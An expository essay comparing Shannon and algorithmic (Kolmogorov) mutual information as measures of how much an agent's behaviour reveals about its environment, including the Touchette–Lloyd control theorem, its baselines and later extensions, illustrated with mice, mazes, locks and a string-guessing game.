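# Shannon and algorithmic measures of what an agent's behaviour reveals about its world

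## Two ways to measure shared information

Anyone who watches an agent succeed can learn something about its world. Suppose a mouse always chews through a yellow box and ignores the blue box beside it. An observer who has never looked into either box, but knows that this mouse always finds the cheese, can infer that the cheese is in the yellow box. How many bits did the observer learn from the mouse's behaviour?

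Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a measure based on probabilities. It compares how uncertain someone is before and after an observation, averaged over everything that might have happened. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure based on computer programs, which counts the bits in the shortest program that prints a particular object. Each approach has its own definition of mutual information, the number of bits two things have in common, and either definition can be applied to an agent and its world.

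In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that a regulator can be good only if it is a model of whatever it regulates. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, repeats a common criticism of their work: their definitions of "model" and "good" were loose, and their proof does not clearly establish the claim. Measuring shared information in bits is one way to make the claim more precise. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much information about a world one could extract from a policy that does as well as possible in it. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. It does not specify the mechanism that produces those actions.

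### Shannon's measure

Shannon starts from a random variable, a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. The term log 1/p(x) is large for improbable values and zero for certain ones, and entropy is its average. If the observer thought the two boxes equally likely to hold the cheese, the entropy was 1 bit, and the mouse removed all of it. An observer who was already 90% sure of the yellow box had only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to lose.

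Entropy can also be read as an average code length. Suppose the value of X is sent in binary using a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. Shannon showed that the best such code needs, on average, at least H(X) bits and less than H(X) + 1. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) bases its comparison of the two theories on this reading, because the length of a codeword can be compared with the length of a program.

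For mutual information, give the mouse four boxes and label them 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit stands for the side of the barn and the second for floor or shelf. X is the box with the cheese, equally likely to be any of the four, so H(X) = log 4 = 2 bits. Y is the box the mouse opens. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. An equivalent form is H(X) − H(X|Y): the uncertainty about X, less the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen Y.

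A mouse with a perfect nose opens the right box every time. Only four pairs of cheese location and opened box can occur, so H(X,Y) = 2, and the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. A mouse with a cold can smell which side the cheese is on but not how high it is, so it picks floor or shelf at random. Its choices still spread evenly over four boxes, but eight pairs are now equally likely, so H(X,Y) = 3, and the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. An observer can learn from its choice only which side of the barn the cheese is on. A mouse that opens box 00 every night has H(Y) = 0, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

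I(X;Y) is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. But it is an average, and a single observation can leave the observer more uncertain, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out. Suppose the mouse hesitates one night in ten. On those nights the cheese is equally likely to be in the blue box or the yellow box, and on all other nights it is in the yellow box. Before watching the mouse, the observer has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about where the cheese is. Seeing the mouse hesitate raises this to 1 bit. Averaged over all nights, watching the mouse still reduces the uncertainty by about 0.19 bits, which is the value of I(X;Y).

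The larger difficulty is supplying the probabilities. This is easy for four boxes and a piece of cheese, but for a single complicated object it is not clear what the alternatives are. In *Algorithmic information theory*, Shen (2014) notes that 4 bits are enough to pick *The Brothers Karamazov* from a list of Dostoevsky's novels, since he wrote at most 16, but that it would be absurd to conclude that the book contains only 4 bits of information.

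### Kolmogorov's measure

Kolmogorov complexity does away with the list. Fix a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer given the right program. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer print x and stop. The programs must form a prefix code, just like Shannon's codewords. (Some authors, Shen among them, drop that condition and write C(x); the difference is at most logarithmic.)

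A short program can produce a string of a million zeros by printing a zero a million times. Apart from a fixed overhead, the program has to contain only the number one million. Writing a number n in a form that marks its own end takes at most about log n + 2 log log n bits, which is 29 bits for a million. A program for the first million binary digits of π needs the same 29 bits and a somewhat larger overhead, even though the digits look like noise, both to the eye and in any count of zeros and ones.

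A typical string of coin flips has no such program. The program "print" followed by the string itself always works, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x plus the bits needed to mark where it ends. Few strings have a much shorter program, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits and each prints at most one string. So of all strings of length n, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string whose shortest program is about a million bits long.

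The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when the computer receives x as free input. Algorithmic mutual information is then the saving:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

which equals K(y) − K(y|x\*) up to a small constant, where x\* is the shortest program for x. The colon marks the algorithmic version and the semicolon Shannon's.

For example, suppose the mouse is now in a maze with a thousand forks. Let x be the list of correct turns, 0 for left and 1 for right, and y the list of turns the mouse takes. If the builder of the maze tossed a coin at every fork and the mouse makes no mistakes, then x and y are the same incompressible string and share about 1,000 bits. If the mouse instead tosses its own coin at each fork, x and y share almost no information. If it takes the wrong turn at every fork, they again share about 1,000 bits, because a very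 short program can convert y into x. The amount of shared information therefore doesn't indicate whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

If the correct path simply alternates left and right, the perfect mouse still agrees with the maze at all thousand forks, but they share only about 17 bits plus overhead, the length of the description "alternate, a thousand times". *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which two people are told to write down a thousand binary digits and both hand in the same string. They seem to have conferred until someone recognises the binary expansion of π, which two people could easily choose independently. Agreement on a string with no short description would be evidence of contact, but the number of matching digits is a poor guide to whether there was any.

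### What the constants hide

The algorithmic measure is not useful for the mouse with two boxes, because "yellow" is one bit long and every statement about K holds only up to a constant that may be much larger.

The constant comes from the choice of computer. Suppose complexity is measured once with Java programs and once with LISP programs. Anyone can turn a Java program into a LISP program by putting a translator in front of it, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction, and neither translator's length depends on the string x being measured. The invariance theorem generalises this to any two optimal computers, whose complexities for any string differ by at most a fixed number of bits, written O(1). A computer is optimal if no other computer gives complexities that are lower by more than a constant. Some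 universal machines are not optimal. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes one that runs a program only if the user types it in twice, which doubles every complexity.

The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can decide the comparison between short ones. Shen says it is meaningless to ask whether 000100010001001 is more complex than 10010000000, because the answer depends on the interpreter. Vitányi makes the same objection to a popular line of experiments that estimate complexities below about 20 bits from the outputs of tiny machines. Those experiments rely on a theorem with its own hidden constant, which he estimates at much more than 100 bits. The statement "x and y are algorithmically independent" therefore has a precise meaning only for families of ever longer strings. For two particular objects, someone has to choose how many shared bits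 count as dependence, and Janzing and Schölkopf deliberately leave that threshold open.

There is also a logarithmic slack, which comes from replacing x\*, the shortest program for x, with x itself in the condition of the identity above. Running x\* produces x, but recovering x\* from x generally requires extra information, namely the number K(x). For some strings of length n, specifying K(x) takes about log n bits even when x is known. Authors who write K(y|x) therefore state their results "up to O(log)". For strings of a million bits, the error is about 20 bits, which is small enough for most arguments. Grünwald and Vitányi report that, at that precision, a linear inequality holds for entropies if and only if it holds for complexities.

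No program can compute K. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this in a few lines, using a version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that twelve words cannot describe". If a 10,000-bit program computed K, we could use it to build a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least 20,000. The second program contains only the original 10,000 bits, the number 20,000 and a handful of instructions, so it is little more than 10,000 bits long. But no program shorter than 20,000 bits can print that string, and this contradiction shows that the program computing K cannot exist.

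The practical obstacle is the halting problem. Finding the shortest program for x would require running all the candidates to see which print x, but some never stop, and no general method can tell which. One can instead run every candidate for t steps and keep the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate falls to K(x) as t grows, but nobody can tell when it has reached K(x). Vitányi shows that for every time limit and every margin of error, there are infinitely many strings whose estimate is still off by more than that margin. A file compressor also gives an upper bound on K(x), but how close it is to K(x) is unknown. No algorithm produces useful lower bounds on K.

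This problem is worse for mutual information than for complexity. I(x:y) adds two complexities and subtracts a third, so combining three overestimates can give a result that is too high or too low. The only safe upper bound is a crude one, that two strings cannot share more bits than the simpler one contains. Every practical estimate of algorithmic mutual information therefore depends on an assumption about what kinds of regularity the data contain.

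### Three pairs

Any measure of how many bits an agent shares with its world has to specify which part of the agent and which part of the world it covers. Researchers measure three different pairs.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2018) measures the information shared between a controller's action and the state of the system it controls. The system starts each run in a state X drawn from a fixed distribution. The controller's state C determines what it does to the system, and the mutual information I(X;C) is the amount of information the controller has gathered about X. If I(X;C) = 0, the control is open-loop, like a throttle or a hand brake, which works the same way whatever state the system is in. Feedback control has I(X;C) > 0. A LessWrong post, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, calls the corresponding policies blind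 and sighted.

Harwood and colleagues measure the mutual information between a policy and an environment. The environment is a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of landing in each state next for each of n states and m actions. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so there are mⁿ of them. The observer at first knows nothing about the table, then learns which policy is optimal for some goal. The mutual information is the amount by which this narrows down the possible tables. The calculation does not use the system's current state.

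Ruffini treats the agent, or regulator, R and the world W as deterministic programs that read each other's output. He says R contains a model of W if their algorithmic mutual information I(W:R) is positive by more than the usual slack. This means that the shortest description of W is shorter when R is given. The definition doesn't require R to hold a working replica of the world's dynamics, and it uses no probability distribution.

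The two measures can differ widely, as the mouse shows. Suppose someone shuffles the two boxes each night, so that the yellow one is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse has to look before it runs, and the direction it runs shares one bit with the state of the barn every night. Its policy of picking yellow also shares one bit with the environment, if the observer had no idea which colour meant cheese, but further nights add nothing to that bit. If the yellow box is instead fixed on the left, the mouse can run left without looking, and the information between action and state falls to zero. The observer who learns the mouse's policy still gains the one bit about the environment.

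Neither number depends on what is in the mouse's head. A mouse with a single reflex and a mouse with a detailed memory of the entire barn may follow the same policy, and only comparing their programs could distinguish them.

The meaning of probability in Shannon's measure also changes from pair to pair. A University of Manchester primer on probability gives the two usual readings: a frequency, such as the ratio that coin flips approach as their number grows, or a degree of belief. Touchette and Lloyd's distribution over starting states is most naturally a frequency, because one can run the system repeatedly and check it. The uniform distribution of Harwood and colleagues is a belief, because there is one environment, which was not drawn at random, and the distribution represents what an observer does not know. This is a reasonable use of probability, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's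 *Interpretations of Probability* mentions subjective probability as a common model of opinion, with learning as the updating of it. But it makes the number of bits depend on the observer as well as the agent, so someone who had put the cheese in the yellow box would learn nothing from watching the mouse.

### Where the two measures meet

It would be odd if two measures with the same unit and the same algebra had nothing to do with each other, and they do agree on average, within limits that one can write down. Let P be a joint distribution over pairs of strings, and let P be computable, which means that some program works out P(x,y) to any precision. Write K(P) for the length of the shortest such program, and E for the average over pairs that come from P. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

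I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ E[I(x:y)] ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P),

up to an additive constant. The average algorithmic mutual information lies no further below Shannon's value than the length of a description of P, and no further above it than twice that length.

The proof first shows that, for a single variable X, average complexity lies between H(X) and H(X) + K(P). The lower bound holds because shortest programs form a prefix code, and by Shannon's coding theorem no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. The upper bound comes from a two-part program for x. The first part computes P, which is enough to construct Shannon's code for P. The second part is the codeword for x in that code, which has about log 1/P(x) bits. Hence K(x) is at most K(P) + log 1/P(x) plus a constant, and averaging turns log 1/P(x) into the entropy. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover (1978), in *Some Equivalences Between Shannon Entropy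 and Kolmogorov Complexity*, had already proved a similar result for sequences of n random symbols, where the program is given n as input. For each computable process, expected complexity stays within a constant of the entropy however long the sequence gets.

Mutual information is a sum of three such terms, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). A program for the joint distribution also yields the separate distributions of x and y, so each of the three averages exceeds its entropy by between zero and K(P). The bounds are lopsided because the two added terms can raise the total by as much as 2K(P), while the subtracted term can lower it by only as much as K(P).

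For a simple distribution, the result gives tight bounds. If a fair coin decides each turn in the thousand-fork maze and the mouse never errs, the distribution can be described as "a thousand fair coin flips, written down twice", and K(P) is around 17 bits plus a constant. Shannon's value is exactly 1,000 bits, so the algorithmic average must fall between about 983 and 1,034 bits, give or take the constant. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi argue in *Algorithmic Statistics* that without this agreement, the algorithmic notion would not be a sharpening of Shannon's for individual objects and would measure something else.

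The theorem still holds when K(P) is very large, but it no longer constrains the two measures, and either can be much larger than the other.

Suppose there is only one maze, with a thousand irregular turns, and the mouse always takes the correct path through it. P puts all its probability on a single pair, so both entropies are zero, and so is I(X;Y). Yet x and y are the same incompressible string and share 1,000 bits. The inequality still holds because a description of P has to include the maze, so K(P) is at least 1,000 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf give a subtler example that involves randomness. Two sources each toss a long row of biased coins many times, independently, but the same irregular pattern determines which coin in each row has which bias. Shannon's measure is zero because the tosses are independent. Still, anyone with enough data from one source can infer the pattern of biases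 and doesn't need to describe it again for the other. The two records share this pattern, but Shannon's measure doesn't count it because it is part of P, which the calculation takes as given.

Statistical dependence can also fail to show up in the algorithmic measure if it takes more bits to describe than it saves. Suppose a codebook pairs every 100-bit string with another at random, x is chosen by fair coin flips, and y is its partner. Given the codebook, x determines y, so I(X;Y) is 100 bits. Without the codebook, though, nearly every pair is just two coin-flip strings with no relation that a short program could exploit, so I(x:y) is close to zero. Describing the codebook would take more than 2^100 bits.

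In all three examples the discrepancy is information about P. Grünwald and Vitányi confirm this by giving every program the distribution P as an input that doesn't count toward the program's length. The average of I(x:y|P) then equals I(X;Y) up to a constant, even if P is not computable. When the two measures are applied to agents, much of their disagreement depends on whether the person measuring already has P.

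### Computing does not add shared information

Both measures obey a rule about processing. In Shannon's theory it is exact: for every function T,

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, and applying T to Y cannot increase the information Y shares with X. For example, the mouse with the cold cannot recover the height of the cheese by further processing what it smelled. If T only renames the values of Y, the mutual information stays the same. If T merges several values into one, it removes a distinction that might have carried information about X. Random processing does not add information either, as long as the randomness is unrelated to X.

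The algorithmic rule has an allowance in it. If f and g are computable functions, then

I(f(x):g(y)) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + K(g),

up to a constant. Leonid Levin found the first results of this kind. In Grünwald and Vitányi's proof the main step is a triangle inequality. Let z = f(x). One way to get from x to y is to compute z from x and then y from z, so the direct route costs no more than the detour: K(y|x\*) ≤ K(y|z\*) + K(z|x\*). Subtract both sides from K(y), and the bound for f appears. Repeating the argument on the other side brings in g.

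The allowance is needed because a function can itself contain information. Suppose f ignores its input x and prints the correct path through the maze. Its output then shares 1,000 bits with the maze, all of which came from f, whose own description is at least that long. K(f) is negligible for a general-purpose rule working on long inputs, but it can account for all the shared information if the rule was written for this particular maze.

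Randomness can get round the rule, but the chance of gaining d bits by luck is at most of the order of 2^−d. A mouse that guesses at ten forks gets all ten right about one time in a thousand, and at a thousand forks its chance is negligible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a version of this for procedures that produce other procedures. Under the heading "no information ex nihilo", it shows that no method, deterministic or random, reliably creates an object with high mutual information about a given one.

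The processing rule applies to agents because one can compute a policy from the agent program by running the program on each possible situation and recording what it does. The policy therefore cannot share more information with the world than the program does, beyond a constant and the bits needed to list the situations. This makes the information found in the behaviour a lower bound on the information in the mechanism, whether that mechanism is a brain, a neural network or a lookup table. It is not an upper bound, because a program may contain any amount of information about its world that never affects its actions.

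The rule also restricts where the bits can have come from. Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that if two objects have substantial algorithmic mutual information, then either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. If a mouse runs through a thousand irregular forks without a mistake on what looks like its first visit, and nothing in the maze guides it, then either it has been there before or whoever trained it had a plan of the maze.

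## A controller that must match a hidden string, over many runs

A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without anyone steering it. An observer therefore cannot conclude from a predictable end state alone that a controller knew anything about the system. The observer first has to work out how predictable the end state could have been if the controller had acted without looking at the system.

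In a simple example game, a computer draws a string x of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The player enters a five-digit binary string a. If a equals x, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs x. The player knows these rules, settles on a policy and plays many times, aiming to make the outputs as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd use low entropy as a criterion for control because stabilising a system means bringing it from a wide range of starting states into a narrow range of final ones. Low entropy is necessary for good control but not sufficient, since a system that always ends up in the same bad state also has low entropy.

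A player who cannot see x has a blind policy and can barely reduce the output's entropy. Entering 00000 never changes the output, which keeps its full 5 bits of entropy. Entering 11111 every time lowers the entropy to 4.94 bits, because the computer then outputs 00000 both when it drew 00000 and when it drew 11111. A player who sees all of x can copy it, so the output is always 00000 and has zero entropy.

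### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the starting state, A the action and Y the final state. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is the inequality

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. If a controller does better than that, its actions must share at least the difference, in bits, with the starting state.

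Touchette and Lloyd first proved this in 2000, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Their later proof is more elementary and also shows where the inequality is loose. It covers a single step from one state to the next, whereas Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, study policies that act over many steps.

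A sighted policy is a mixture of blind ones, one for each action. Suppose a player sees the first four digits of x, copies them and always enters 1 as the fifth. If this player enters 10111, then x must have been 10110 or 10111, with equal probability. Across all runs with this action, the outputs have the same distribution as those of a blind player who always enters 10111 in a game where the computer draws x only from those two strings.

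In general, someone who sees the action a can use Bayes' rule to work out the distribution p(x|a) of starting states that go with it. The distribution of final states on those runs is

p(y|a) = Σ p(y|x,a) p(x|a),

summed over x, and a blind controller that always takes action a would produce exactly this distribution if the system started from p(x|a). No blind controller reduces entropy by more than ΔH_blind, so

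H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ ΔH_blind.

This holds for every action. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often the controller takes it, gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

The second term is the entropy of the final state for someone who knows the action, but the theorem is about someone who does not. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and replacing one with the other keeps the inequality true:

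H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Finally, we add the mutual information I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides. The left side becomes H(X) − H(Y), and the result is the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd give a one-bit system for which the bound is exact. The system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Flipping only swaps the two states, so a blind controller cannot reduce the entropy (ΔH_blind = 0). A controller with a perfect sensor flips the system whenever it reads 1. The final state is then always 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

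How much a controller can reduce the system's entropy also depends on how it uses its information. Suppose the system is a position on a line, spread around zero in a bell curve, and the sensor adds bell-curve noise with the same spread. The reading then carries half a bit about the position. A controller that moves the system back by the full reading replaces the position with the noise, so the entropy does not change. If it moves the system back by half the reading, the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd derive the best fraction of the reading to use for any ratio of signal to noise.

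### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The proof applies the blind limit to p(x|a), which can differ greatly from the original distribution. In the game, the computer draws from 32 strings, but the blind player in the proof faces only the two compatible with a. The proof therefore does not allow the more natural comparison, which is with a blind controller that faces the same starting distribution.

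The inequality is false with the more natural baseline. A harsher version of the game shows this. After a wrong guess, the computer outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random, and it draws x from only two strings, with equal probability. A player who sees which one it is gets 00000 every time, so the entropy falls by 1 bit, and the player has used 1 bit of information. A blind player can do no better than bet on one of the two strings. Half the time this fails and the output is nearly random, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48, a reduction of −2.48 bits. With this baseline, the inequality would require 1 to be at most −2.48 + 1, which is −1.48.

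When the computer always draws the same string, a blind player can enter it every time, and the entropy remains zero throughout. In the harsher game, no blind policy does better than zero from any start. The correct baseline is therefore zero, and the theorem's bound becomes 1 ≤ 0 + 1.

In the original game, a blind policy can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, which is the baseline. The player reaches this limit if the computer draws only 00000 and 11111, each half the time, and the player always enters 11111, because the output is then always 00000. For any fixed action, at most two starting strings lead to the same output, so seeing the output leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the start, and the game can remove no more entropy than that. Choosing the action at random does not help, because some fixed action always does at least as well as any random mixture, as Touchette and Lloyd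 prove.

The baseline can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to a chaotic system, in which small differences in position grow at every step. If every available action stretches a small interval by a factor of at least 2^λ, a blind controller loses at least λ bits of predictability per step. Just keeping the system inside an interval of fixed width therefore takes at least λ bits of information per step. If small differences double at each step, for example, the controller needs at least one bit per step.

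### How much an observer can certify

A player who sees the first k digits of x, copies them and fills in the rest with 1s shares exactly k bits with the starting state. For such players, the table gives the entropy of the output and the information an observer can infer from it, which is the entropy reduction minus the 1-bit baseline. The last column is for an observer who also records the player's actions.

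| Digits seen (true information in bits) | Output entropy | Certified from the states alone | Certified when the observer also records actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | 4.85 | nothing | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.64 | nothing | 1.06 |
| 3 | 4.11 | nothing | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The theorem holds in every row but is mostly not very informative. A player who sees three of the five digits reduces the entropy by 0.89 bits, less than a blind player could achieve from the most favourable start, so the theorem certifies 0 bits. For a player who sees four digits, it certifies 1.17 of the 4 bits.

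The digits also lower the output entropy by very different amounts, 0.09 bits for the first and 2.83 for the fifth. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* describes the theorem as a rule that each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. That limit holds for the total, but a single bit of information can remove more than one extra bit of entropy.

The proof shows where the four-digit player's other 2.83 bits went. Most of them disappeared in the step from H(Y|A) to H(Y). When this player guesses wrong, the output is x itself, so its first four digits reveal what the player entered. The output therefore still shares information with the action, 1.89 bits on average, and the last step of the proof gives this away. An observer who records the actions can stop one step earlier and use

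I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y|A) − ΔH_blind,

which certifies 3.06 bits. The remaining 0.94 bits are lost because the inequality allows every action the full 1-bit blind reduction, and only one of this player's sixteen actions achieves it. That action is 00001, which sends both of its possible starting strings to 00000.

Recording the actions makes a theorem less useful, though, because someone who can also record the starting states can calculate the mutual information directly. The original inequality is useful because it requires only the states before and after, so it applies to a controller whose actions nobody can see.

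An experimenter who controls the starting states can also tighten the bound by restricting them. Suppose the computer draws only strings that end in 1. The starting entropy is then 4 bits, the four-digit player guesses right every time, and the output entropy is zero. By the theorem, the player must have at least 3 bits of information, a conclusion that doesn't require looking at the actions. In the harsher game, where the baseline is zero, the same test raises the lower bound to the full 4 bits, compared with only 1.52 bits for this player with the usual 32 starting strings. The best test therefore gives the controller enough information to succeed every time, in a game where a blind controller could not reduce the entropy at all.

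### What a bit is worth

The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a player can know all of x and still fail. If the player always enters the bitwise opposite of x, such as 10011 for 01100, the output is always x. Its entropy stays at 5 bits, which is slightly worse than for a player who always enters 11111 without seeing x. If the output did not depend on the action, every policy would do equally well, however much the player knew.

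Information can also be far more useful than its number of bits suggests. John Wentworth asked whether observing n extra bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimisation. He measured optimisation by giving the system a randomly chosen goal and counting the bits about that goal that someone could recover from the outcome. By this measure, a system that can produce any of eight outcomes on request performs 3 bits of optimisation.

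Wentworth's counterexample uses a password to show that 50 bits of observation can add a million bits of optimisation. An action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the password, the system guesses right about once in 2^50 attempts, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. With the password, it transmits a million bits.

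This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, though it looks like a contradiction. Suppose a safe contains a million random digits, and entering the right 50-bit password sets them all to zero. A player who can read the password removes a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information, while a blind player facing the same safe removes about a billionth of a bit. But ΔH_blind is the most a blind player can remove under any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. Under that distribution, a blind player who always enters that password clears the safe on every run, so ΔH_blind is already a million bits. The theorem therefore allows the player who reads the password to remove up to a million and fifty bits, and a reduction of a million bits doesn't show that the player used any information. The theorem's limit of one extra bit of entropy reduction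 per bit of information applies relative to a blind controller under the starting distribution that suits it best. Relative to a blind controller under the same distribution, there is no fixed limit per bit.

A lock is artificial, so the rate might be less extreme elsewhere. A follow-up to Wentworth's question, *One Bit of Observation Can Unlock Many of Optimization*, argues that a few bits can have such large effects only if the world is already set up to allow it, and asks whether locks would ever arise under "natural" laws. I(X;A) measures only knowledge of the state the world is in, not knowledge of how the world works. It therefore doesn't count the knowledge used in an apparent example without a lock, the Haber process. Specifying the catalyst takes few bits, and whoever knows it can make fertiliser for millions of people. Similarly, the blind player who enters 11111 rather than 00000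 is using knowledge of the game's rules, but I(X;A) is zero for that player.

If bits do not measure value, it makes sense to count the two separately. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani track both the reward an agent can still expect and the information it still has to process to choose its actions. Their algorithm finds the best trade-off between the two. An organism with limited processing capacity may do better with a policy that earns slightly less reward but needs far fewer bits.

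Expected reward cannot usefully replace entropy in the theorem. It is an average over pairs of starting state and action, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best pair. If the baseline allows any starting distribution, a blind player can always start in that pair's state and take its action. No sighted policy can beat this baseline, so the inequality still holds but certifies zero bits in every case.

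### Goals stated as a target distribution

The generous baseline is therefore the main weakness of the theorem, and two later results replace it with a blind player who faces the same starting distribution as the real one. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

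*Do-Divergence* compares Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts the molecules of a gas by watching them, with a blind counterpart that takes each action as often as the demon does, but without regard to the molecules. The divergence of the demon's outcomes from the blind outcomes is at most the mutual information between the demon's actions and its observations. This is because the demon's pairs of observation and action diverge from the blind pairs by exactly that mutual information, and the gas then processes both in the same way, which cannot increase the divergence. For the four-digit player in the original game, this bound implies at least 1.64 bits of mutual information, compared with 1.17 from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

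An extension of the theorem from August 2026 adds a goal. Entropy rewards any predictable outcome, including outcomes nobody wants, and it penalises goals that call for variety. A good poker player, for instance, sometimes raises, sometimes calls and sometimes folds with the same hand, because opponents could exploit a player who always did the same thing. The extension therefore states the goal as a target distribution g over outcomes. A policy's loss L is the divergence D(g‖p) of the target from the outcomes p that the policy actually produces, averaged over starting states. If L_blind is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve from the same starting distribution, then

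L_blind − L ≤ I(X;A) + a correction of order √L.

When the policy hits its target exactly, the correction disappears, and the policy must share at least L_blind bits with the starting state.

The extension's example is a person who has to run an errand. It rains on half of all days, and the person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The target is to go out every day, taking the umbrella only when it rains. A person who cannot see the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide about the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Someone who meets the target 99% of the time, whether or not it rains, has a loss of about 0.01 bits.

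The difference of 0.99 bits needs a correction before it is a valid lower bound on the information. If this person follows a forecast that is wrong one day in a hundred, the forecast shares only 0.92 bits with the weather, and the person's choice of umbrella cannot share more. The inequality would be false without the extra term, so a better proof could not remove that term. After subtracting it, the extension still gives a positive lower bound.

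The original theorem establishes nothing here. A blind person can stay at home every day, which makes the outcome completely predictable and removes the full 1 bit of entropy in the weather. The competent person fails one day in a hundred, so some entropy remains and the reduction is only 0.92 bits, which makes staying at home the better policy when measured by entropy.

The new baseline is also easier to calculate than the original, which requires a search over all possible starting distributions. A simple procedure starts with a blind policy that picks every action equally often, then repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that make the target outcomes more likely. It converges to the best blind policy as long as, from every starting state, some action gives each target outcome a chance of occurring. The baseline player can also receive part of the information, such as a public weather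 forecast. The inequality then bounds what the real player knows beyond the forecast.

The extension requires someone to specify the target, and it can give a useful answer only if the observer has guessed the controller's goal more or less correctly. The original theorem needs no assumption about what the controller is trying to do. Both results concern probability distributions, so an observer has to watch many runs to use them. A version for a single run would need Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy.

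## The same controller judged on a single run

Suppose the player plays the game only once. The rules stay the same, but x and a are now 1,000 digits long, because the constants in the algorithmic theory would be too large relative to a five-digit string. The player enters a, and the computer outputs 1,000 zeros. How much did the player know about x?

Shannon's measure is undefined here without a joint distribution for x and a, and a single run is compatible with very different distributions. If the computer chose x by tossing fair coins and the player copied the result, I(X;A) is 1,000 bits. If every run would have produced the same x and a, it is 0.

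An observer could try to get many runs from one by treating each digit as a separate run. Janzing and Schölkopf consider this approach for two matching strings. If every pair of digits is an independent draw from one distribution, a thousand matches are overwhelming evidence of statistical dependence. But the matches are no evidence if each string is a single value of a string-valued variable, because the distribution may put all its probability on the one pair that occurred. The digits are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires an assumption about where the strings came from.

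Algorithmic mutual information needs no such assumption. If x has no description much shorter than itself and a equals x, they share about 1,000 bits. If the player instead encrypts x with a 128-bit key and enters the result as a, they still share about 870 bits, because anyone with a and the key can recover x. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can detect the connection between two such strings if the encryption scheme is good.

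### A lock whose code never changes

The two measures differ most when nothing varies. A locksmith tosses a coin 1,000 times, sets a lock to the resulting code and never changes it. An agent opens the lock every day by typing the code. I(X;A) is zero, as it was for the mouse that ran only one maze, but the code and the action share about 1,000 bits of algorithmic information.

By the definition in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, this agent is blind, even if it reads the code off a label every morning. The theorem cannot show otherwise, because the starting state has no entropy to reduce. An agent that reads the label and one that has memorised the code behave identically while the code stays fixed, but changing it overnight would distinguish them.

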